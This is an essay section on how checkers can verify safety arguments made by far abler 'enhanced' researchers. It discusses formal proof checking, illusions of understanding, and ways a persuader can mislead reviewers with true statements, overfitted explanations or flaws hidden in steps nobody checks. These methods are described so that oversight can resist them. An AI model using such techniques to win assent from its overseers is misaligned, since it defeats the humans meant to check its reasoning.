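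### Teaching taste by example

When someone can't explain their taste, they may still be able to pass it on. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with a teacher and pupil of very different ability. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

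Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The grandmaster who improved most went from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

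This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues checked that examples of a concept taught the weaker AI better than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, but they didn't repeat that comparison with people.

The grandmasters also learned without being given reasons. They never saw a name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may leave something out. Individual moves were easier to explain. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward and then back to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The detour provokes Black into pushing a pawn that helped to shelter the king. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice a few moves later works only because Black has pushed that pawn. A strong player can check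 every part of that explanation without knowing what this puzzle has in common with the others.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to expect that general concepts will often be hard to name. They looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. An enhanced researcher would probably be easier to understand than a chess network, since she would have a human brain and could answer questions.

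Teaching by example doesn't satisfy the legibility requirement, however well it works. The grandmasters scored a point whenever they agreed with AlphaZero, which is a fair measure in chess because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. But if an enhanced researcher trained checkers on her own examples until they shared her sense of which safety arguments were sound, their growing agreement with her would look like learning even if she was wrong.

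### When people can't say why

Researchers may not be able to put all of their taste into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. He thought scientists recognise a good problem in a similar way, before they can say what makes it good.

He was probably right, but the requirement can still work when a good deal of knowledge is tacit. If a witness recognises a man and can't explain how, the police can still confirm his identity from his passport, without learning how she knew. Tacit knowledge is a problem only when there is no separate way to check the claim, as will often be the case in conceptual research.

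People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one they thought best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice.

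An honest enhanced researcher could make the same mistake. She might have an excellent record of spotting bad ideas but sincerely give reasons that played no part in her judgement. Her record would then be evidence that the process behind her judgements is reliable, but little evidence that the reasons she gives are sound. Checkers shouldn't excuse a weak step in her argument just because she is usually right.

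Having to give reasons can even make the judgement worse. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to describe. The students weren't trained tasters and the stakes were low, so the effect may be smaller for a skilled researcher. But the worry is reasonable, and AI systems trained to make their work easy to check also tend to lose some accuracy.

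As a simple precaution, the researcher could record her verdict and her confidence in it before she writes any reasons. If her confidence rises from 60 to 95 per cent while she writes a persuasive defence of her own plan, the checkers should ask what she learned in that time.

### How an idea is found and how it is justified

The legibility requirement asks researchers only to justify their ideas, so it may not matter whether they can describe where the ideas came from. The requirement depends on a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it holds. An idea can come from a dream or a lucky mistake and still be right.

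In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Many were correct and some astonished Hardy, but some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false. His intuition was extraordinary, but he believed the false claims too, so mathematicians had to find proofs to know which formulas they could use.

A later justification was enough there because a proof doesn't get weaker when we learn how its author found it. But most safety arguments weigh considerations for and against, and their strength depends partly on what the author left out. Suppose an enhanced researcher feels sure that a plan is safe and then finds six good reasons to think so. Those reasons may settle the matter if they were the only important considerations. But if she passed over fourteen others because they seemed unimportant, much of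 the case still rests on her taste, which the checkers can't see.

The researcher with forty answered objections left her checkers in the same position. They can confirm a gap she points out, but not her claim that there are no others. Her notes on what she considered and rejected would let them question some of her choices, but wouldn't show anything she never thought of.

### Problems that are hard to explain

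The requirement could also affect what people choose to study. Benson-Tilsen claims in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that the most important technical problems in alignment tend to be illegible, so people who work on them find it harder to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) He thinks these problems are illegible because minds are large and complicated, and many of their important features don't yet fit into neat experiments or mathematics. He says researchers who stick to what they can measure or prove are looking where it is easiest to search.

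He offers this as advice from about a decade of trying, and says he gives no evidence for it. It is also hard to test, because a problem that nobody can explain might be deep or just confused, and the people who have worked on it longest aren't neutral judges. Still, the incentive he describes is plausible. If institutions act only on arguments that others can reconstruct, an ambitious enhanced researcher has a reason to pick topics where she can produce them.

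Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses "legible" and "illegible" a little differently. For Dai, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until it is solved. They may deploy despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it brings deployment closer while the illegible ones remain. On this view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

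The argument depends on leaders stopping when they see an unsolved problem. One reader doubted this in the comments, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, and that people often come to understand a problem by working on it while they only half understand it. Both objections seem worth weighing against Dai's conclusion, but the main worry remains, because leaders who might ignore even a visible problem will not wait for a solution to one they cannot see.

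That worry applies to the legibility requirement. A safety argument could address every problem that people know how to state but omit one that they don't. Checkers could still reconstruct it from its premises, find every step in order and approve it. Another reader of Dai's post asked about the dangers of requiring problems to be legible before they can inform decisions. The reply was that the most important illegible problem might be that decision-makers don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can understand.

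Funders could reduce the problem by backing an enhanced researcher's hunches about what to study, perhaps based on her earlier results. She would then have years to work on something she couldn't yet explain. The requirement might even lead her to do what Dai wants, because she would have to make the problem legible before anyone could use her solution.

### What survives translation

Noticing is the easiest part of research taste to put into checkable reasons. An enhanced researcher who sees that a definition is too narrow, or that two steps rely on the same doubtful assumption, can point to the problem and let others check it, even if they might never have found it themselves. Weighing considerations is harder to put into such reasons, but the loss may be smaller than it seems, since experts often weigh things badly and checkers can do some of the weighing openly. The judgement that nothing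 important is missing is the hardest, and unfortunately anyone who approves a safety argument has to make it.

This suggests treating her doubts and her confidence differently. If she strongly feels that a plan is unsafe but can't say why, people can reasonably wait while she and others look for the reason. The requirement allows this, though a false alarm would waste some time. The delay should have a limit, or she could block the plan forever without explaining why. But nobody should launch a superintelligence because of her equally strong but unexplained feeling that the plan is safe.

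How often people would need to rely on such feelings depends on how good safety cases can become. Africa reports Carlsmith's view that several independent lines of evidence could make them reasonably easy to verify. If so, checkers could mostly assemble and weigh separately checkable pieces of evidence, and an enhanced researcher's sense that the whole case is sound would matter less. Otherwise, Africa thinks, judging the case as a whole will remain essential and impossible to break down into simpler work.

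## Understanding an argument and verifying it

People who accept an argument may be relying on its author, on their own understanding or on a check. Most patients who take the diabetes drug metformin believe it works because a doctor said so. A biochemist might believe it because she understands how the drug lowers blood sugar. A regulator believes it because patients in trials did better on metformin than without it, which probably wouldn't have happened if the drug were useless. Only the regulator relies on verification, a procedure that would probably have exposed an error if there were one.

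Verification doesn't require understanding. As Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), people have taken metformin for over 70 years, and researchers still don't fully know how it works. Feeling that you understand a claim doesn't verify it either. For centuries doctors could explain in detail how bloodletting was supposed to restore the balance of the body's four humours, but the treatment mostly made patients worse.

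Under the legibility requirement, people must understand an argument rather than defer to the researcher who made it. This protects them only if those who understand an argument, or think they do, would usually notice if it were wrong.

### Checking a proof without following it

Lean, the language that Project LANA is using on Mochizuki's theory, can verify a proof that nobody understands. Someone writes out the theorem and its proof in Lean, down to the smallest step. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules, regardless of the author's fame or skill at explaining.

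Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with AI, passed such a check the day after he unveiled it. The hypothesis, open since 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a function closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians could not have absorbed the proof in a day, but they already had better evidence that the hypothesis was true than they have for most published theorems.

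Many mathematicians dislike this way of getting answers, even when the answers are correct. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies are now producing true-or-false answers too fast for mathematicians to do this.

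Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He thinks that ideas of understanding, and even of valid proof, have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, which he doesn't see as necessarily a flaw.

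This dispute is mostly about what mathematics is for. Someone who has to approve a safety plan wants to understand the argument for it mainly to guard against error. When the question is whether a theorem follows from its axioms, checking the proof in Lean protects against error better than understanding it does.

A checker can even verify a claim while learning nothing about why it is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced proofs that allow this, called zero-knowledge proofs, in the 1980s, and Micali, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson soon found one that uses map colouring. Suppose a researcher says she can colour a certain large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard. She wants to convince a checker that she has one without showing it to him.

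She first swaps the three colours at random, so every red region might become blue and every blue one green. She colours the map this way and covers each region with a card. (On a computer, encryption replaces the cards.) The checker picks any border, and she lifts the two cards on either side of it. If the colours match, the colouring is invalid. If they differ, she starts again with a new random swap, and the checker picks another border.

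Say the map has 100 borders. If she has no valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing her. Her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. After 2,000 rounds it is about 1 in 500 million. The checker sees only two different colours in each round, and because of the swapping they could be any two, so he learns nothing about the colouring. He also picks the borders himself, so he doesn't have to trust that they were picked at random, as readers did with the twenty numbers in the test for primes.

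Computer scientists know how to turn any formal proof of manageable length into a colouring puzzle of this sort. In principle, then, an enhanced researcher could convince everyone that she had a formal proof of a theorem without revealing any of it.

On a strict reading, the legibility requirement would forbid people to rely on such a theorem, or on one whose proof Lean has checked but nobody can follow. That seems too strict. Checkers may use a premise they can test for themselves, and they can test a theorem by running its proof through Lean. They would still have to understand what the theorem says.

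### What a formal check leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement exactly as typed, but the statement may not mean what people think. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. Experienced users know this, but such conventions can make a formal statement much easier to prove than the claim it should express. A statement can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is a theorem, since there are no even primes above 2.

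An alignment theorem could fail in the same ways. Suppose an enhanced researcher proves in Lean that any AI system that meets certain conditions will never deceive its operators. The theorem would be correct but useless if nobody could build a system that meets them. Her definition of deception could also be too narrow, for example if it leaves out true but misleading statements. Because the theorem is about a mathematical model of an AI system, somebody also has to judge whether the real system is enough like the model.

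This problem mostly doesn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians already agree on what it means, though no one has proved it. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of deception, harm or agency, and looking for good ones is a large part of conceptual alignment research. If a proof were formal, checkers could still skip several hundred pages of it and spend all their time on a few pages of definitions. But they would have little except their own understanding to judge those definitions by.

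### Why clear ideas get less scrutiny

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, explains how a feeling of understanding can keep people from finding a mistake. He assumes that people have limited time and meet far more evidence and argument than they could assess, so they need some way to decide when they have thought enough about a question. He also assumes that they often go by feel, and so keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear.

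He then argues that people can find something clear without understanding it. This must be possible if clarity is to work as a shortcut, because checking whether you had fully understood something would take the long investigation the shortcut is meant to avoid.

His last premise is that people who really understand a subject can quickly sort new cases, see connections, and produce explanations and pass them on, but a set of ideas can give people the same sense of ease without being accurate. He concludes that people may stop examining a flawed set of ideas before they find the flaws, because the ideas already feel clear. Someone who doesn't care about the truth can exploit this by making the ideas as pleasing as possible.

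But this can happen without anyone intending it. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' scores on multiple-choice tests of critical thinking into a database. There the scores counted as evidence that a course taught critical thinking, writing and moral reflection, then that the department did, and finally that the university was living up to its core values. Nguyen could explain exactly how each level supported the next, and felt in command of the subject. An honest enhanced researcher could likewise write a safety case whose parts connect neatly but which rests on a doubtful measurement.

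The weakest premise is that people use clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. Nguyen calls it a supposition and says it needs more evidence. He supports it with experiments in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or in an easily readable font. He also thinks it explains why conspiracy theories and simple metrics are so hard to give up. He acknowledges a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that trusting what is easy to process works well if most of the statements people encounter are true. Nobody knows whether that condition would hold for enhanced researchers' arguments about alignment.

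Nguyen also notes, as Carlsmith does, that some fields expose mistakes much faster than others. If a sense of clarity misled someone checking a conceptual argument, they might not find out in time to correct the mistake.

Nguyen's remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept. This might catch some bad arguments, but good arguments also feel clear when somebody explains them well. It may also be hard to do if Nie is right, in *The dark side of clarity* (2024), that the feeling of clarity can sometimes compel belief. It seems better to decide in advance what checkers must do before approving an argument, regardless of how they feel about it.

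The philosopher J. D. Trout, who wrote about the "sense of understanding" in 2002, goes further. According to Nguyen, Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling, because biases corrupt it so easily, and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community with generations to get things right, but not people who have to make decisions every day. Checkers would be more like the scientists, since they could spend months on one argument, but a conceptual argument may not predict anything they can test in time.

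### Experiments on the sense of understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on how much people overrate their understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing how each one works, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

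People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated that understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers have reported it in experts as well as novices.

A more charitable interpretation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. It is also unclear what the falling ratings measure, because Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated lowers them too. Writing an explanation may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which part they had missed.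 It still seems worth requiring checkers to explain an argument in writing before asking them how well they understand it.

Those participants fooled themselves without help, but other psychologists have studied the effect of a good speaker. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues showed students a 22-minute recorded lecture, which the same instructor delivered either confidently or hesitantly. Students rated the confident instructor much higher, but didn't consistently do better on the test. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that a fluent instructor also made students more confident that they had learned the material. The experiments didn't directly test whether fluency leads people to accept false claims. But they suggest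 that checkers' confidence in their grasp of an argument will depend partly on its delivery.

The feeling of having understood something is sometimes misleading. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students on large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, which make students do more of the work. Both groups covered the same content and got the same handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. Rebuilding an argument from its premises is more like the active class, so checkers who do it may be less satisfied than those who read a polished explanation. An institution that asked its checkers which method helped them more could easily pick the worse one.

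### Whether experts do better

Isaac Newton once gave a correct answer and a bad explanation for it, as Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In the 1690s someone asked him which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly worked out that it was the first, which has a chance of about 67 per cent, compared with about 62 and 60 per cent for the others.

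Newton also offered a reason in words. A player who needs one six wins whenever a six turns up, but a player who needs two can throw a six and still lose. The same reasoning would apply to dice loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, but with those dice the order reverses, and the chances are about 82, 84 and 86 per cent. Newton's calculation had verified his answer, but his explanation was wrong, even though many readers would have found it more satisfying than the calculation.

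Shiffrin and colleagues think that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Their essay relies on examples and doesn't measure how often this happens. The illusions they list include an explainer's belief that the listener has understood and a listener's belief that the explainer has. An enhanced researcher could easily hold the first belief while a checker holds the second.

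Experts can also defer to an author without meaning to. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report three online experiments with 190, 71 and 214 research mathematicians, who rated from 0 to 100 how far each argument persuaded them. About half, chosen at random, saw who had written it. One argument, by Timothy Gowers, gives reasons short of a proof for thinking that π contains a million sevens in a row. Another, by J. E. Littlewood, supports a theorem with only a picture. The last was a formal proof, taken from a textbook in the first and third experiments and from George Pólya in the second.

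| Argument | Experiment 1: unnamed → named | Experiment 2: unnamed → named | Experiment 3: unnamed → named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal reasons (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof | 82 → 80 | 79 → 79 | 90 → 84 |

The authors' names added 10 to 24 points to the informal arguments but made no reliable difference to the formal proofs. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that a name matters only when readers are still unsure after reading the argument. Relying on a name can be sensible. One mathematician commented that a reputable author would surely mention any contrary evidence he knew of. But in the third experiment, the names still added more than 11 points even though participants were instructed to use only the information in the argument.

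In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result on authority, and sometimes aren't fully convinced by a proof they have read.

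Most conceptual arguments about alignment are more like Gowers's reasons than Pólya's proof, so an enhanced researcher's name would probably make them more persuasive. Institutions could hide the name, though in a small field people might guess it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos didn't test arguments with false conclusions. They also didn't test formal proofs so hard that readers remain unsure of them, but they predict that the author's name would again matter for such proofs.

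### When understanding counts as verification

Understanding is still worth asking for, because it gives people abilities that others lack. On Nguyen's account, people who really understand a subject have a working model of it, which they can use to make predictions, investigate further and classify new cases, and they can communicate what they know.

Newton's dice show how this helps to find errors. With fair dice, each player needs the average number of sixes, which is one from six dice, two from twelve and three from eighteen. The chance of reaching the average is well above a half with few dice and falls towards a half as the number of dice grows, so the player with six dice does best. With the loaded dice, the averages are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, all above what the players need. The number of sixes tends to stray proportionally less from its average when more dice are rolled, so the player with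 eighteen now does best. Anyone who understands this can predict the reversal before calculating the chances. Newton's reason implies no reversal, so the calculation shows that it is wrong.

The choice of test matters. If the dice show a six only one time in ten, the chances are about 47, 34 and 27 per cent. The correct explanation and Newton's both predict that order, so a test using only those dice would have seemed to confirm Newton's reason.

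A checker's understanding counts as verification when the checker uses it to predict or work out a result that would probably be wrong if the argument were flawed, and compares that result with something other than the author's word. It is best to write the prediction down before making the comparison. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists preregister their hypotheses, recording them before they see the data, as a way to discover what they don't understand.

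Checkers can partly verify a conceptual argument by testing what it implies. Suppose an enhanced researcher argues that a training method leaves an AI system with no reason to deceive its operators. Checkers could use her argument to predict how a small model would behave after researchers had deliberately rewarded it for deception, record the prediction and then run the experiment. They could also apply her reasoning to cases where everyone knows the answer. If the same reasoning would also prove that no employee ever cheats an employer, one of its steps or premises must be wrong.

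These tests are harder to find for claims that apply only to a superintelligence. Checkers can still look for errors in the argument, but finding none verifies it only if they would probably have found any that existed. That is reasonable to assume for a slip in algebra, but much less so for a mistake that a far abler author looked for and missed.

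## How an abler arguer can win assent to a false conclusion

Rebuilding a proof should expose a fault in it if the proof states every step. But most arguments also depend on unstated choices, such as which facts to mention and how to group them. An enhanced researcher could make those choices badly while every stated step looked sound.

### Choosing what checkers see

The simplest way to mislead someone with true statements is to leave out other true ones. Suppose a researcher has run twelve experiments on a training method. Six of the results each double the odds that the method is safe, and the other six each halve them, so a checker who began at even odds should stay there. If she reports only the six favourable results, the odds rise to 64 to 1 and the checker becomes more than 98 per cent confident that the method is safe, without making any mistake in his arithmetic.

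Kumar, Themelis and colleagues give a real example in a 2026 essay on criticism of AI. Critics often point out that a chatbot query uses about ten times as much energy as a Google search. The essay accepts this figure but adds that both amounts are tiny. A year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about 14 tonnes for the average American. Readers who hear only the ratio can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

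An arguer can also mislead by grouping unlike cases together. In 1986 Charig and colleagues, a team of British doctors, compared treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery worked for 273 of 350 patients (78 per cent) and a newer keyhole procedure for 289 of 350 (83 per cent), so the keyhole procedure looks better. But surgery did better on both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 per cent against 69). Its total was lower only because doctors used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. A checker who saw only the totals could recalculate them and find no error. An enhanced researcher could mislead people in the same way by combining the results of easy and hard safety tests, and a checker would have to think of separating the tests to notice the problem.

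### Explanations that fit better than the truth

Those checkers were missing information. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2019), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam studied a case closer to a pure ability gap, in which everyone already has the same data and the persuader supplies only an interpretation.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. In fact, all her companies have the same fixed chance of success. Before seeing her record, the investor considers every value of that chance equally likely. The standard formula divides the number of successes plus one by the number of companies plus two, which gives 4/7, or 57 per cent. The entrepreneur replies that she changed after her second failure, so only the last three companies count. The same formula then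 gives 4/5, or 80 per cent.

The investor can test both stories by how probable each makes the actual record. With one fixed chance, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. On the entrepreneur's story, it is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, which is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Her false story makes the record five times as probable as the true one does, so an investor who judges by fit will believe her.

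Her account fits so well partly because she picked the turning point after seeing the results. If she had said only that her chances changed at some point, and the investor had averaged over all four possible points, the fit would have been 3.8 per cent, still more than twice that of the true account. To resist her argument, the investor also needs to judge how often entrepreneurs really change like this.

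The need to fit the evidence does limit what a persuader can make a listener believe. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor called Pat thinks that 20 per cent of funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75 per cent chance of a good year and a bad fund a 25 per cent chance. After one good year, he gives a fund a 43 per cent chance of being good, but he won't invest below 50 per cent. His broker can't persuade him that a good year proves the fund is good, because good years would then be as rare as good funds, and Pat's own view makes the good year he saw more likely. But the broker can say that every good fund has a good year and so do about 19 per cent of bad ones. This fits the evidence as well as Pat's view does and raises his estimate to 57 per cent, so he invests.

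More data doesn't necessarily help checkers, because a longer record gives a persuader more places to claim that something changed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that even someone who wants people to reach the right belief is often better off telling an untrue story that leads there and fits the past too neatly, because a rival can't easily offer a more convincing one. An enhanced researcher who was right about a plan might therefore give checkers a bad argument for it.

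The conclusions of this mathematical theory depend on assuming that listeners never invent their own explanations and make no allowance for the persuader's freedom to choose one after seeing the data. Checkers who rebuild an argument should look for other explanations and allow for that freedom. But they would have to think of the true explanation, or at least a better one than the persuader's, which is harder when the persuader is much abler than they are. The theory does support making authors answer questions in public, because a persuader can sometimes win over two different people by telling each a different story in private when no single public story would convince both.

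### Flaws in the steps nobody checks

Checkers may not look at a bad step even when it is written out. In a hypothetical argument of 100 steps, one is wrong, and checkers have time to examine 40. They notice 80 per cent of the flaws they examine. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any step, they catch it 32 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.8). If it is among the 60 steps they skip, they never catch it.

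An author who knows which steps checkers tend to skip could hide a flaw there. Checkers can prevent this by choosing their 40 of the 100 steps at random after she has finished writing, which brings the chance of catching the flaw back to 32 per cent. Three teams that chose their steps and worked independently would catch it about 69 per cent of the time. A single team that rebuilt all 100 steps would catch it 80 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to demand a full reconstruction.

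The flaws in an honest author's argument are unlikely to be spread at random either. She has already corrected the mistakes she noticed, so the rest tend to be in steps that looked too routine to examine. Checkers with similar training will probably find the same steps routine. The 80 per cent figure is also generous if she is far more capable than they are.

### Claims that take longer to answer than to make

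In 2009 the writer Julian Sanchez called some bad arguments "one way hash" arguments. A one-way hash is a kind of fingerprint that a computer can quickly produce from a message but can't easily turn back into the message. The arguments Sanchez had in mind are short, intuitive and just clever enough to sound like an insight, but rebutting them requires first explaining several unfamiliar ideas.

He had in mind online debates between biologists and believers in intelligent design. One familiar claim is that evolution breaks a law of physics, because disorder always increases and living things are highly ordered. The claim takes one sentence to make, but to answer it a biologist has to explain that the law applies to a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, that the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and that order can grow in one place while disorder grows overall. If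 each such claim takes a minute to make and an hour to answer, a critic would need a full working week to answer forty of them.

The legibility requirement removes some of this advantage. Checkers can keep people from relying on a claim without refuting it, by reporting that they couldn't reconstruct the argument. But the claim about evolution is easy to reconstruct from its two premises. The faulty premise sounds like textbook physics, so checkers might accept it without testing it.

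Sanchez concluded that people outside their own field often do better to trust the expert consensus than to judge the arguments themselves. He assumed that a specialist could spot the flaw in a misleading argument. If only other enhanced researchers could spot the flaw in an enhanced researcher's argument, unenhanced experts would be in the layperson's position, and following the consensus would mean trusting the people the requirement is supposed to check.

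### Why nobody has to lie

An honest researcher can do all of this by accident. She reports the evidence that seems relevant, groups it in the way that makes sense to her and prefers the explanation that fits. If she already believes the conclusion, each of these choices will tend to favour it. Kumar and colleagues make this point about both AI executives who predict astonishing progress and the industry's critics. They think both groups mostly believe what they say, and that incentives lead them to accept weak arguments.

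Higher cognitive ability doesn't seem to protect people much from favouring their own side or overlooking their own biases. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Most rated others as more biased than themselves. People with higher cognitive ability showed this blind spot at least as strongly, and people who didn't show it were no better at avoiding the biases. Ability does help with some reasoning errors, but in other research Stanovich and West found that it has little to do with how far people favour evidence for their own side.

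Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that ability can make bias worse. In an experiment they first circulated in 2013, they showed about 1,100 Americans invented results for a skin cream meant to treat rashes. The rash improved in 223 of the 298 people who used the cream and in 107 of the 128 who didn't. Many people see the large number 223 and decide that the cream works, but users did worse, with 75 per cent improving compared with 84 per cent of non-users. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same kind of table labelled as data on gun control and crime. In this version, people who were good with numbers did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and political opponents who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't.

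Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy", but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. So it seems wrong to say that cleverer people are generally more biased, though nobody has shown that ability removes the bias. These studies compared ordinary people, mostly on politics, so they are weak evidence about someone seven standard deviations above the mean.

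Benson-Tilsen agrees that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder when the matter is concrete and close. People rarely jump off a roof because they believe they can fly, but they can much more easily stop worrying about something abstract that will happen in twenty years. He adds that understanding can make an abstract danger feel concrete, as when someone knows that a used needle can carry disease. Enhancement might help in this way. For now, though, the behaviour of a future superintelligence remains extremely abstract.

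Review can select for persuasive arguments even when the author is sincere. Suppose a wrong argument has a 10 per cent chance of getting past a panel, and its author revises and resubmits it until the panel accepts. If the chance stays the same each time, the argument has a 65 per cent chance of getting through within ten attempts. In practice the chance would probably rise, because each objection shows her which part to rework. She may think she is improving the argument, but she reworks the steps reviewers objected to, and a flaw that nobody noticed remains. Panels can reduce the problem by counting the attempts and giving the final version to people who haven't seen the earlier ones.

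Agreement among enhanced researchers would add to the pressure to accept their conclusion. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if many people who were obviously smarter than today's AI developers said that general AI was too dangerous to build, developers would find it harder to carry on. He calls this "proof by intimidation" and counts it as a benefit, but the pressure would be just as strong if all those people had made the same mistake.

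### Kempe's proof

Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem is probably the most famous false proof in mathematics. Kempe was a London barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley at Cambridge. Wilson (2004), in *Kempe, Sir Alfred Bray*, notes his early reputation for clear thinking and fairness. In 1878 Cayley asked the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had proved that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe announced a proof in *Nature* in July 1879 and, at Cayley's suggestion, sent the full version to the *American Journal of Mathematics*.

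Kempe started from the fact that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. His method was to remove that country, colour the rest of the map, and then put the country back. The rest of the map is smaller, so he could colour it the same way, and so on down to a single country. He therefore only had to show that one of the four colours is always free, or can be freed, for the country being put back.

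If a country's neighbours use at most three of the four colours, it can take an unused one. Kempe dealt correctly with the harder case, where four neighbours are, in order around the country, red, blue, green and yellow. He took the patch made up of the red neighbour and every country reachable from it through only red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout this patch keeps the map properly coloured. If the patch doesn't include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free. If the patch does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue neighbour's blue-yellow patch then can't reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow there leaves blue free.

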